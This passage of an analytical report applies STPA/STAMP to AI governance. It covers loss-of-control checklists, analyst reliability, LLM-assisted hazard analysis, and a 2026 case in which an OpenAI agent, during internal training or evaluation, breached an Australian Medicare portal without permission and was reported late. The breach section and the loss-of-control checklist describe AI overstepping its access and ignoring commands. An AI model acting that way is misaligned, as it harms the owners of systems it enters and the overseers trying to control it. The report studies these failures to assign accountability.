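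| Reddy and colleagues | Changes that break four airline rules don't run | Measure how often each check is wrong | Nobody named |

Other applications of STPA to language-model systems also tend to focus more on software than on people. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that uses a language model to assist with hazard analysis. The controllers are the model, a layer of validators, a program that compares several answers, a gate that controls what the tool exports, and an on-call engineer. The analysis produces 29 principles, each tied to a specific place in the code, which is very useful to a programmer who wants to know where a rule takes effect. However, the on-call engineer is the only human controller, and the person in that role changes with the rota.

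*Hazard Analysis for RAG-LLM Systems* (Charnetzki and Pomales, 2025), a study for the US Defense Department, examines language models that look up documents before answering. Charnetzki and Pomales reduced the hazards to six scenarios, such as a poor answer that nobody notices, and matched each to suitable tests. For the unnoticed answer, they suggest measuring how accurate the answers are and watching whether users spot the bad ones. Such tests would help an auditor check whether a duty has been met, but the study doesn't assign the duties, and its use case is fictional.

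In *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems*, Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham (2026) had one team use a security version of STPA to protect an imagined system in which a single operator supervises several surveillance drones through an AI agent. A second team, which knew little about the design, identified five responsibilities that any such system must have and looked for ways to make it fail at them. The first team's design included all five responsibilities. The defenders had not anticipated about half of the attacks, and about half would have succeeded at least partly.

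That result suggests that one round of STPA won't find everything, although the evidence comes from a single exercise on paper. One of the attacks was to flood the operator with alerts. A fraudster could do the same to the shop's reviewer by filing hundreds of small claims before a large one, so the reviewer's job includes security.

The people who write a rule are easier to overlook than the program that enforces it. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* that public descriptions of how AI companies control their own coding agents specify several enforcement mechanisms but not who writes the policy behind each one. In the shop, the equivalent would be a refund tool with a $200 limit that nobody remembers setting.

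The platform team should therefore record which version of the rules was in force for each refund, who approved that version, and what the identity service returned. An investigator using CAST would need this record to explain a bad payment. As *AUDITA* (2026) points out, courts, insurers and regulators also need to know who was responsible, and the same record can help them find out.

A person has to make some decisions before the program runs. Suppose the identity service goes down on a Saturday night. Sankar and colleagues' program blocks a call whenever evidence is missing, while Reddy and colleagues' checks let a call through if the check itself crashes. The shop's honest customers would have to wait until Monday under the first design, while anyone who noticed the outage could collect $900 under the second. The platform team can build either design, but the policy owner has to choose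 between them.

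## Developers of advanced AI: company roles, legal duties and late notification

The refund shop has no authority over the company that trained its model. Only people inside that company can decide how to train the model, when to release it and when to switch it off. For companies that develop the most advanced models, a more serious worry than misdirected refunds is that people could lose control of the models altogether.

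STAMP explains accidents as failures of control, so it seems a natural way to study how people could lose control of a system that contains AI. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) uses it to classify the ways this could happen.

### A checklist for losing control

Researchers use "loss of control" to mean different things, from a powerful AI breaking out of a laboratory to a society slowly becoming too dependent on AI to overrule it. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which guides companies in applying the EU's AI Act, defines it as the risk of humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". STAMP can cover all of these because it says people have lost control of a system once the system no longer keeps to its safety constraints, however long that takes.

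Barrett and colleagues draw a single control loop. The controller is human, for example the employees of a company that provides an AI service. The controlled process is a system that contains an AI. Commands reach the process through an actuator, and information comes back through a sensor. Barrett and colleagues then consider how an advanced AI could disrupt each part of the loop.

| Part of the loop | What the prompts ask about | Example |
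| --- | --- | --- |
| Controller's rules | Safety constraints that are missing, vague, dropped too early, too slow to apply, or that people are unwilling to enforce | A company depends on the AI for its revenue and won't take it offline |
| Controller's process model | Wrong beliefs about the AI's goals, abilities or past behaviour | A company overestimates the AI and gives it a job it can't do |
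| Controlled process | An AI that ignores commands, or follows only some of them | The AI ranks its goals differently from its designers |
| Actuator and sensor | Commands or information that arrive late, wrong or not at all | Staff take too long to install an update |

The prompts about the controller's rules are the most useful for finding duties, because they concern decisions that people make. For instance, a company or a government may relax its safeguards after a period without accidents, taking this as proof that the safeguards were unnecessary. The warrant holders lost their influence in roughly this way in the MIT team's simulation of NASA.

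Barrett and colleagues also consider why nobody may have set a constraint. Regulators may be too slow, or each company and government may think the job belongs to somebody else. They add that agreement may be mathematically impossible, citing Arrow's theorem, which shows that no way of combining people's rankings of three or more options can satisfy a short list of fairness conditions. This seems too pessimistic, because Arrow's theorem also applies to speed limits, and governments set those without a perfect way of combining everyone's preferences.

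Barrett and colleagues argue for using STPA on advanced AI partly by analogy with companies. A chief executive controls thousands of people who collectively know far more than the executive does, and analysts have used STPA on such organisations. They admit that AI may differ in speed and in how widely it could deceive people. Another difference is that a chief executive can make a department head answer for a department, whereas a model can't hold a duty.

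The full checklist is a table whose eight columns record the phase of the system's life, the hazard, the control action, two levels of classification for the loss scenario, the type of cause, a description of the cause, and the feature of AI behind it. It has no column for the person or body that should prevent the problem. The hazard in every row is "System safety constraint X not met", and the analyst must supply X.

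That is reasonable for a set of prompts that analysts are supposed to fill in for their own systems. But Barrett and colleagues also offer a version that runs from causes to effects, which they expect to interest people who work on AI governance, since regulation might address some of the causes. This version lists many causes but leaves regulators to work out whom to regulate.

### An intelligence agency that monitors chats

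In the worked example, a national intelligence agency gets legal access to the chats of people it suspects of planning terrorism. An AI agent reads the chats and flags any that suggest a bomb plot, and a human intelligence agent acts on the flags. The loss is a bomb exploding in a crowded area, and the hazard is a threat that nobody has identified.

The human controllers get feedback by checking samples of both flagged and unflagged chats and by comparing the AI agent's flags with news of threats from other sources. They can update the AI agent, tell it to look for new terms or ignore old ones, add another round of screening, or take it out of service.

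The unsafe control actions follow STPA's four types. The controllers might leave a bad AI agent running, update a good one unnecessarily and introduce errors, withdraw a bad one too late, or put it back into service while wrongly believing it is safe. The loss scenarios are more varied:

- The controllers get the error rate wrong when they check the samples, so they change the AI agent when they shouldn't or leave it alone when they should change it.
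- They have come to rely on the AI agent and keep using it even though it makes mistakes.
- The agency decides on an update, but testing or internal approval holds it up while the plotters change their vocabulary.
- The AI agent learned during training to put a high value on privacy, and it doesn't flag chats when a flag would identify the people in them.

Each of these could lead to a duty. One person could be responsible for the error rate, and another for the deadline for approving updates. But the example refers only to "human controllers". It doesn't distinguish the analyst who checks the samples from the manager who can withdraw the AI agent, or specify who grants the approval that causes the delay.

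Assigning the sampling duty would also show that whoever holds it needs better feedback. If one in 10,000 unflagged chats contains a missed threat, an analyst who reads 500 of them at random has about a 5% chance of finding one, and would need to read about 30,000 to have a 95% chance. The analyst could do the job perfectly and still report every month that the system misses nothing. The agency would do better to plant invented threats among the chats and count how many the AI agent flags, and somebody would need the authority to do that.

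The list of losses also affects who is protected. It includes the bomb but not the arrest of someone who made a bad joke. The controllers are supposed to keep false alarms within limits, and one row of the detailed table mentions people affected by false alarms, but no hazard concerns a false accusation. An analyst who started from this list would probably write a duty to catch more threats but none to clear innocent people.

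### What lies above the loop

Barrett and colleagues state that they consider only one human controller, one simple loop, and the period when the system is in operation. They exclude groups of AI agents, systems that improve themselves, and people who deliberately undermine the controls. They don't address how to give an AI the goals its developers intend (alignment) or whether anyone should build more capable systems. They haven't compared their framework with one built on another method, and they describe its application to AI more capable than humans as an open question.

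Management and regulators are also out of scope, except for a note that they influence which constraints the controller has. This is the most important omission for anyone trying to identify duties, because a company's directors decide how many people review incidents and whether those people can overrule a product team. In a loop with only one human controller, those decisions are already fixed.

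The same problem affects their best argument for modelling a system that may be impossible to control. They say that if analysts try and fail to draw a control structure for it, the designers may realise that they shouldn't build it. That would be very valuable, but somebody would have to be able to cancel the project, and that person is probably a senior manager, who isn't in the diagram.

Two other analyses cover more of the company. According to Mylius, Elif Ayvali's *Beyond Alignment* (2025) applies STPA to the broader process of developing AI, which includes decisions people make before a system goes into use. Mylius's own analysis covers an imagined deployment inside an AI company. One unsafe control action it identifies is that the team expected to halt the deployment does so too late, which could happen if the team lacked the authority to act alone.

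Mylius reported in September 2025 that all the leading developers had published safety frameworks, which set out the capabilities that would trigger extra precautions and what those precautions would be. To identify risks, the frameworks mentioned workshops with experts, internal discussions and forecasting, but none described a systematic way of looking for hazards. Experts in a workshop can notice a missing duty, but they are more likely to do so if someone has listed who is responsible for what, as the MIT team did for NASA.

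### How a definition can leave out an organisation

Part of the reason may be how people define AI safety. Roel Dobbe, who co-wrote the Dutch studies of welfare systems, makes this argument about the International AI Safety Report, a survey of risks and remedies by 96 experts. He wrote his response, *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025), in February, a week after the report came out.

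The survey's glossary defined a system as one or more AI models combined with other components, such as a user interface or a content filter, and defined an AI system's safety as avoiding harmful outputs. Dobbe objects that these definitions leave out users, operators and working procedures. Anyone who starts from them will think of changing the model, the filter or the interface, and is less likely to think of training staff, rewriting a procedure or banning a use.

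He also thinks the survey confuses safety with reliability, which Leveson used the chemical reactor to distinguish. A facial recognition system's accuracy can make it dangerous if its operator wants to persecute a minority. A weather model that is often wrong can be safe to use in aviation, because crews get fresh measurements and train for sudden changes. In both cases, the outcome depends on people and organisations that a test of the model would not cover.

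The survey warned that a general-purpose AI could malfunction and cause serious harm even when its users meant none. In his response, Dobbe asks whose intentions matter when such harm is called "unintended". Ordinary users can't be expected to spot a hidden flaw, but once developers know that a kind of malfunction occurs, they can foresee it. He argues that those who develop or deploy the system are then responsible for preventing the harm. Otherwise the user becomes a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control, much like the "liability sink" that Ryan and colleagues describe.

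Dobbe's criticism isn't entirely fair to the survey, which did recommend approaches from system safety, as he acknowledges. He objects that the summary omits this recommendation. He made a similar complaint about the draft of the EU's Code of Practice. Separate working groups were handling technical and non-technical measures, and he feared that nobody would consider how the two interact.

Dobbe concludes that safe general-purpose AI is an oxymoron, because safety depends on how people use a system and a general-purpose model has no particular use. He would prefer simpler, more specialised systems wherever lives are at stake. That may be good advice for a hospital, but developers could also use the argument to avoid responsibility, by agreeing that safety depends entirely on context and then saying that only their customers are responsible for the context.

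Dobbe's own point about foreseeable malfunctions is the best answer to such a company. A developer can't know every use of its model, but it knows things about the model that its customers don't, and it can act on that knowledge. The developer therefore has a duty to tell people what it has found, whatever they were using the model for, and even if they weren't using it.

### Ninety-two days from the breach to the prime minister's office

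In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, which runs Medicare, had not asked for the agent's help and was not an OpenAI customer in this matter. It learned of the breach in September. The analysis below is this report's own interpretation and covers only the notification.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. The breach took place early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented it internally by 12 August, after looking back through billions of training and evaluation runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia at 2.42 am on 10 September. The news took another nine days to reach the prime minister's office, the National Cyber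 Security Coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute.

Of the 92 days, 54 passed before OpenAI documented the breach, another 29 before it told Services Australia, and the last nine while the news moved through the government.

OpenAI's notice went to an address meant for the public to report security problems. Services Australia's cybersecurity team found it during a daily check on Friday afternoon, almost 36 hours after it arrived. On Monday the team began testing whether the problem was real, and on Tuesday, 15 September, it confirmed that it was. Services Australia also told the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber intelligence agency, that day, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which draws on reporting by the *Guardian*. Services Australia didn't contact OpenAI for details until 22 September.

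| Who | When they learned of the breach | What they did next | Feedback they lacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's security team | By 12 August | Emailed Services Australia on 10 September | A prompt signal that an agent had entered somebody else's system |
| Services Australia's cybersecurity team | 11 September | Confirmed the problem and told the Signals Directorate on 15 September | A warning from its own portal in June; an urgent notice from OpenAI in August |
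| Prime minister's office, cyber coordinator and AI Safety Institute | Nine days after OpenAI's email | Joined the government's response | A direct notice from OpenAI, or a quick one from Services Australia |

In STPA, a notification is feedback. OpenAI couldn't order Services Australia to act by email, but the agency couldn't protect its portal from a problem it didn't know about. Somebody should have provided a good channel for such notifications, as with complaints about Avola. The only channel with a known address was a public inbox that somebody checked once a day.

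The email may also have given its readers the wrong process model. OpenAI described a "security vulnerability", and the agency's security chief passed on word of "a potential vulnerability". People who report a vulnerability have usually found a weakness without using it to break in, but in this case an agent had already used it to get in. OpenAI explained this in the email and said it had found no evidence of access to patients' records, but the staff seem to have handled the email as a report to verify rather than as an intrusion to escalate.

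OpenAI's explanation for its delay is believable. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). He said OpenAI had since learned that it is better to tell people early, even with partial information. He also agreed that the breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email.

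This explains the 29 days but does little to excuse them. OpenAI already knew which agency had been affected, and it could have sent a short warning in August and the details later. The email it eventually sent was only five paragraphs long. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and said it should have handled its response better.

News of the breach may also have been slow to reach OpenAI's leadership. Bot Mutiny relays a report that Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September, and that Altman didn't mention the breach. Either the security team's finding had not reached Altman after several weeks, or he knew and didn't disclose it. A sensible set of duties would cover both possibilities.

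### A duty to look as well as a duty to tell

*Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) reports the complaint that OpenAI was too slow to warn Services Australia of a breach. The obvious remedy is a deadline. If OpenAI had been required to warn any affected organisation within three days of documenting a breach, Services Australia would have been warned by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it was.

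But 57 days would still have passed since the breach. A deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident can't shorten the time before it learns, which was the longest of the three delays here. Such a deadline also slightly rewards a company for not looking. OpenAI says it found the breach in a review that it began after a separate July incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. Without that review, even a strict deadline might never have started.

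A control structure makes this easier to see because it shows the team that runs the agents separately from the team that reports on them. The following duties would cover each of the delays.

| Duty | Possible holder | What the holder needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Check within days whether any agent entered an outside system without permission | The OpenAI team that runs the training or evaluation | Searchable logs, staff or software to review them, and authority to stop the run |
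| Warn the affected organisation within three days, and send details as they emerge | One incident officer at OpenAI | Authority to write before the investigation ends, and a list of urgent contacts |
| Read serious notices the same day, including at weekends, and pass them on | Services Australia's security chief | A monitored address, and a rule for what to escalate |
| Tell ministers and the other agencies | The National Cyber Security Coordinator | A notice from the company as well as from the affected agency |

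The duty to warn is the easiest to check, since an auditor only has to compare two dates. The duty to look is much harder and more expensive. Kwon's company told Australians that it was spending more than $500,000 a day to review past activity, using AI models on around 7,000 dedicated processors to search about 50 petabytes of data. Checking each run soon after it finishes would probably cost less than searching years of activity at once, but an agent can do a great deal in a day, and a person would still have to judge the doubtful cases.

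Early warnings also create work for the recipients. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations around the world of incidents involving its agents. If every developer reported every odd event on partial information, agencies would have to sort through many false alarms, and a real warning could sit unread for longer than 36 hours. The threshold for reporting therefore matters as much as the deadline. Entering a non-public part of another organisation's system seems serious enough to report at once, while an attempt in which the agent was blocked and stopped trying could go into a monthly summary.

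This case also falls outside Barrett and colleagues' framework. They consider only systems in operation, and the agent was in internal training and evaluation. They also leave out the layers that contain company management and public bodies, and the late notice involved OpenAI's management and several public bodies. Their prompts would still have helped with one part of the problem, since they include delayed feedback. But the prompts wouldn't have helped establish who at OpenAI was responsible for notifying the Australian government.

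### What Australia has decided so far

In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson writes that government has to step in if companies can't or won't take responsibility for safety, but that it is much better for company management to do it. One reason is that public standards can take years.

The Australian government ordered a rapid review in September and accepted all 18 of its recommendations on 10 November. One is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", covering misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents that involve agents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The review also called for options for a "failure to prevent" offence.

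Accepting a recommendation to consider a measure does not create a duty. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the published review sets no reporting rule and no start date. The government also plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), and legislation could follow in 2027.

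The regulator would be able to demand an explanation, which no body could do when the notification was made in September. Both OpenAI and Anthropic told the parliamentary committee that they would welcome mandatory reporting. This is a limited form of acceptance, because a duty is easier to welcome before anyone has set the deadline, the threshold or the fine.

It is harder to tell whether the government has examined its own nine-day delay as closely. The prime minister's department ran the review with the cyber coordinator, the Signals Directorate, the AI Safety Institute, the Office of AI and Services Australia, so the agency that left the email unread for a day and a half helped to review what had happened. The reviewers therefore had good access to the facts but little independence. The government published the recommendations but not the findings, so outsiders can read what officials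 intend to consider, but not why a notice about a breached government portal took nine days to reach the people responsible for national cyber security, or which of them is now responsible for preventing another such delay.

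## How far the duties depend on who does the analysis

The duties suggested for OpenAI and the Australian government come from one reading of a single timeline. Services Australia received the notice first, so another analyst might have made it responsible for telling ministers and left out the cyber coordinator. Anyone asked to accept a duty can fairly ask whether a second competent analyst would have given it to them.

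Disagreement between analysts is a bigger problem for duties than for hazards. If two analysts find different hazards, the organisation can combine their lists and is usually better off. But if they assign the same duty to different holders, combining the lists gives it to two people, and each may leave it to the other. Researchers have tested how well analysts agree on causes, risks and requirements, but none of the tests below directly compares duties.

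### Four analyses of a ferry accident

*Four studies, two methods, one accident* (Filho, Jun and Waterson, 2018) compared four analyses of the 2014 sinking of the South Korean ferry *Sewol*. Two used STAMP, and two used AcciMap, the method Stanton and colleagues preferred for the Tempe crash. The two STAMP analyses shared 65% of the causes they identified and the two AcciMap analyses shared 38%, but the overlap between the two methods was only 8%.

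An overlap of 65% is fairly good for a complicated disaster, though it comes from a single pair of analyses. The 8% is more troubling because it suggests that the list of causes depends heavily on the method. Some of the gap may come from wording, since it is harder to judge whether two descriptions refer to the same cause when the methods use different vocabularies.

Filho and colleagues also compared recommendations, which are closer to duties. The STAMP analyses made a wider range of recommendations, spread over several levels of the system, while the AcciMap ones tended to address the system as a whole. A recommendation aimed at one level is easier to turn into someone's duty. But the 65% refers to causes, so we can't infer from it whether the two STAMP analyses would have assigned the same duties to the same people.

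According to *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023), earlier comparisons of methods mostly assessed how easy they are to use and how useful their results are. One example is Underwood and Waterson's 2014 study, which applied three accident models to a train derailment at Grayrigg in England.

### Thirty analysts and the Tempe crash

The 2023 study was much larger. The researchers trained 30 people who worked in safety or a related field to use CAST, AcciMap and a newer method called AcciNet. The participants practised on the *Herald of Free Enterprise* disaster, then analysed the Tempe crash on their own, with an hour for each method. They repeated the process four weeks later.

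For CAST, each participant received a finished control structure with 14 control and feedback links, and a list of 17 factors that had contributed to the crash. Participants matched each factor to a link, then classified it as a particular kind of control or feedback failure. The researchers compared each participant's answers with the ones that participant had given four weeks earlier. They also compared the answers of ten experienced participants with one another.

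| Method | Typical agreement between two analysts | Typical agreement of one analyst with their own earlier answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CAST | 57% | 54% |
| AcciMap | 42% | 56% |
| AcciNet | 42% | 55% |

The researchers wanted more than 80%, and every method fell well short. Agreement between analysts was highest for CAST, but its task was probably easier, since the AcciMap participants had to work out the relationships among 37 factors.

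Of the tasks in these tests, matching factors to links is the most similar to assigning duties. Two analysts typically agreed on 61% of the matches, or about ten of the 17 factors. For example, one factor might be that Uber's supervisors rarely looked at the video of their drivers. One analyst might attach it to the link between supervisors and drivers, which suggests that supervisors should watch more video. Another might attach it to the link between managers and supervisors, which suggests that managers should give supervisors time to watch the video, and should check that they do. Both choices are reasonable, but they give the duty to different people.

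Participants in the test also did not have to draw the control structure, a step on which analysts could easily differ. The researchers write that agreement would have been lower if participants had drawn it. An analyst can't give a duty to somebody who is missing from the diagram, as hospital management was in the sepsis case.

On the other hand, most participants were new to these methods, and only two of the 30 claimed medium or high expertise in CAST. People who used CAST agreed with one another about as much as with their own earlier answers, which suggests that many were unsure how to apply the categories rather than settled in different opinions. More training and a clearer list of failure types, both of which the researchers recommend, might therefore help a good deal.

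*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* also describes a study by Igene, Johnson and Long, in which three teams used AcciMap in health care and found 15, 21 and 31 causal links. The teams were more consistent about the people and processes directly involved than about the organisation above them. If the same is true of CAST, analysts will agree least about the duties of managers, which were already the vaguest in the Tempe case.

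### Comparing STPA with older hazard analyses

The best-designed comparison of STPA with older methods is *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015), which divided 21 students into three groups. Each group used STPA, FMEA and fault tree analysis once, each time on a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft's collision-avoidance system. The students had two hours of training in each method and then two hours to write safety requirements for the software.

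| Method | Share of all requirements written | Share of all types of requirement | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

STPA took longer but produced roughly 10% more requirements per minute than FMEA. The students found the three methods about equally easy to use.

The shares in the first column add up to 100%, so they measure how much each method contributed to everything the groups wrote, not how much of a complete list it found. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner sorted the requirements into types partly by Leveson's own list of control flaws, which may have favoured STPA. Each average also comes from only three group reports. The result is still useful evidence that beginners find more with STPA, but it concerns what software should do and doesn't show who should be responsible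 for it.

Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2022) found in *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods* that analysts identified more risks with STPA than with two other systems-based methods. But for all three methods, agreement was only weak to moderate, both when analysts repeated their own work and when the researchers checked it against a reference analysis.

McCormack and Read got a better result for STPA in *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*. Of the four methods they compared, STPA came closest to a benchmark analysis of an invented manual-handling job. However, a different analyst used each method, so the person who used STPA may have been the best of the four. Google's pilot doesn't show how much the analyst matters either, because it covers only one pair of engineers, and a second pair might have found something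 different.

One remedy is to have several people do the analysis separately and then pool their results. *Network hazard Analysis and Risk Management Systems risk assessment validation* tested a different method and found that individual participants did poorly against an expert analysis, but their pooled results were significantly better. The researchers who ran the Tempe test point out that pooling can also collect everyone's mistakes.

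I think the trade-off is usually worthwhile for hazards, because a team can review a doubtful hazard and drop it. But for each duty, the team has to choose one holder or explicitly divide the work. Disagreements between the separate analyses would make a good agenda for the meeting where the team decides this, since people in the organisation may be confused about the same things.

### Language models as analysts

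STPA involves a lot of repetitive work, which analysts may want to give to a language model. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) calculate in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* that a small system with 20 control actions could produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios.

Early attempts to use language models for STPA went badly. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out STPA on their own. ChatGPT generally did better, but both models failed to apply systems thinking or to build on their earlier answers. The second failure is serious because each step of STPA depends on the one before. Raeisdanaei and colleagues report that Qi and colleagues tried ChatGPT on emergency braking and electricity demand and found the results unreliable without human intervention.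 In two other early tests, about half the output or less was correct.

Raeisdanaei and colleagues got much higher scores from GPT-4o on the handbook's wheel brake example. People supplied the losses, hazards and control structure, and the model wrote 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. Reviewers judged 39 of the unsafe control actions and 49 of the scenarios to be correct and useful.

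The score for the scenarios is hard to trust. The researchers had included hazards from other examples in the handbook, and 22 of the 50 scenarios concerned those instead of the brakes. One was "Satellite communication error prevents scientific data collection". The reviewers marked all 22 as correct and useful, although a satellite fault is irrelevant to the design of aircraft brakes. The handbook is also public, so the model may have seen it during training. The researchers deliberately left responsibilities out of the experiment.

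*Who Analyses the Analyser?*, a 2026 study, used newer models as well as older ones. The model proposes the controllers and control actions, and ordinary code then creates a slot for each of STPA's four types of unsafe control action. The model has to fill each slot or explain why that type doesn't apply, so it can't skip any.

The researchers ran this tool with models from five companies on an emergency braking system, an infusion pump and a drone's landing system. GPT-4o produced an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system, and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 183. The tool lists at most four unsafe control actions for each control action, so 183 require at least 46 control actions, while 45 require at least 12. Much of the difference therefore probably comes from how many controllers and commands each model included when building the control structure, a step that the Tempe test left out.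 When the researchers repeated the runs with four of the models, the counts usually changed little. A company that always uses the same model may get consistent results and not notice what the model regularly omits.

The tool also shows how much measured agreement depends on how items are compared. An early version compared items by their identifiers and reported total disagreement when two models had only named the same controllers differently. The next version compared the words in each item. A further check that compared meanings found 43 to 61 percentage points more agreement on losses, hazards, unsafe control actions and constraints. The overlap figures for the *Sewol* could be just as sensitive to how the researchers matched the causes.

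Stronger models seem to do better, though it is unclear by how much. When the tool analysed its own design, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together covered all eight principles the researchers had derived for governing such tools, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini covered three. The researchers conclude that the model's ability is the limiting factor. But the weaker pair covered six when the researchers removed all written principles from the prompt, so the prompt or chance must explain part of the gap. The scoring also relied on keywords. Developers have since released stronger models, so these scores are a poor guide to what the best models can do now.

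Another test used 20 requests designed to provoke mistakes such as invented citations. Adding 21 principles about how to do STPA to the instructions raised the share of requests handled fully safely from 10% to 80%. Adding a general list of principles about being helpful, harmless and honest had almost no effect.

One of the 21 principles concerns responsibility, and the tool checks that the analysis states explicitly, in the active voice, who is responsible. It also rejects vague words such as "adequate" and "timely". These are good rules for writing duties, but a sentence can follow them without naming anyone who could answer for the result. In an analysis of a code-review assistant, for example, the models wrote that "the Orchestrator SHALL ingest" outside code as untrusted data, and the orchestrator appears to be a program. A model could add the team that maintains the orchestrator, but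 it would have to ask the team members whether they had time for the job and accepted it.

### When the analysis becomes a ritual

Even a reliable analysis helps only if somebody acts on it. Kroll and colleagues cite a 2023 study, in which Rismani and colleagues interviewed machine-learning practitioners about safety engineering, as evidence that practitioners struggle to connect controls on individual components with the hazards of the whole system. According to other research they cite, practitioners have trouble using their companies' internal safety and ethics tools, and say that organisational structures and incentives get in their way.

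It is hard to find an owner for an STPA of an AI system. The team that trains a model can change the model, but the hazard may come from how a customer uses it. A team that owned an analysis of the whole system would keep finding problems it had no authority to fix. The natural owner is somebody senior enough to assign work to all the teams involved. Such a person rarely has time to draw control structures, but they could own the decisions and leave the drawing to somebody else.

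Kroll and colleagues consider STAMP promising for AI but leave open whether its usefulness carries over. The method may need to change for learned models, because nobody writes down their behaviour as a procedure. They also ask whether describing social harms in the language of engineering loses what matters to people who care about human values. The ombudsman's staff had much the same worry about the map of Avola.

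Researchers have also long disagreed about whether extra controls make a complex system safer. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that they add complexity, which creates new ways to fail. Kroll and colleagues side with Leveson, who replies that controls can help if engineers derive them from an explicit model of the system and keep checking them against it. I find this convincing, but a great deal then depends on the control structure, which different analysts may draw differently.

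Kroll and colleagues are also concerned about what organisations do with a finished analysis. A company could produce a control structure, hundreds of unsafe control actions and a table of responsibilities without changing anybody's job. Documentation can become one of the "expensive but meaningless rituals" that the accounting scholar Michael Power described. A large volume of irrelevant or incorrect documents can be worse than none, because it hides the risks it should reveal, and language models make that volume much easier to produce. If no accident follows, the company may conclude that the analysis worked, although it may only have been lucky.

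Their positive argument is based on traceability, the ability to follow a system's behaviour back to the requirement or decision that produced it. Large construction projects use checklists that record changes on site and pass them between specialists, and aircraft carry flight recorders. Software tools automatically save every version of the code, but teams rarely keep an equally careful record of why the requirements changed.

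Such records help only if people use them when they set requirements, approve a release or investigate an incident. The record for a duty could include who assigned it, which finding it came from, when the holder accepted it and what the holder has done since. An outsider who suspects that the analysis was a formality could ask the company to name one decision it changed. The developers of Google's road-closure program could answer that they rewrote their design because of the analysis.

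People also need the power to act on what they find. Before the *Challenger* accident, engineers repeatedly warned against launching in the cold but couldn't stop the launch. Appointing an official critic isn't enough, because in experiments a devil's advocate has little effect when colleagues regard the criticism as a formality. Kroll and colleagues argue that the organisation has to agree in advance to treat certain concerns as decisive, so that nobody has to argue the case again each time.

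They give Google's error budgets as an example. According to Google's book on site reliability engineering, the budgets take the politics out of negotiations between reliability engineers and product developers. Kroll and colleagues reply that the politics moves to an earlier stage, when leaders agree to abide by the budget. Leaders can often still override the budget, but the culture is deliberately set up to make this difficult, and they have to explain the override in a written review afterwards.

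An advance commitment also makes disagreement between analysts less harmful. Suppose a hospital decides, before its sepsis alert goes live, that a named doctor will switch the alert off if it misses more than an agreed share of cases. A second analyst might have chosen the head of the department instead, perhaps rightly, but the doctor has accepted the duty and everyone at the hospital knows whom to call.
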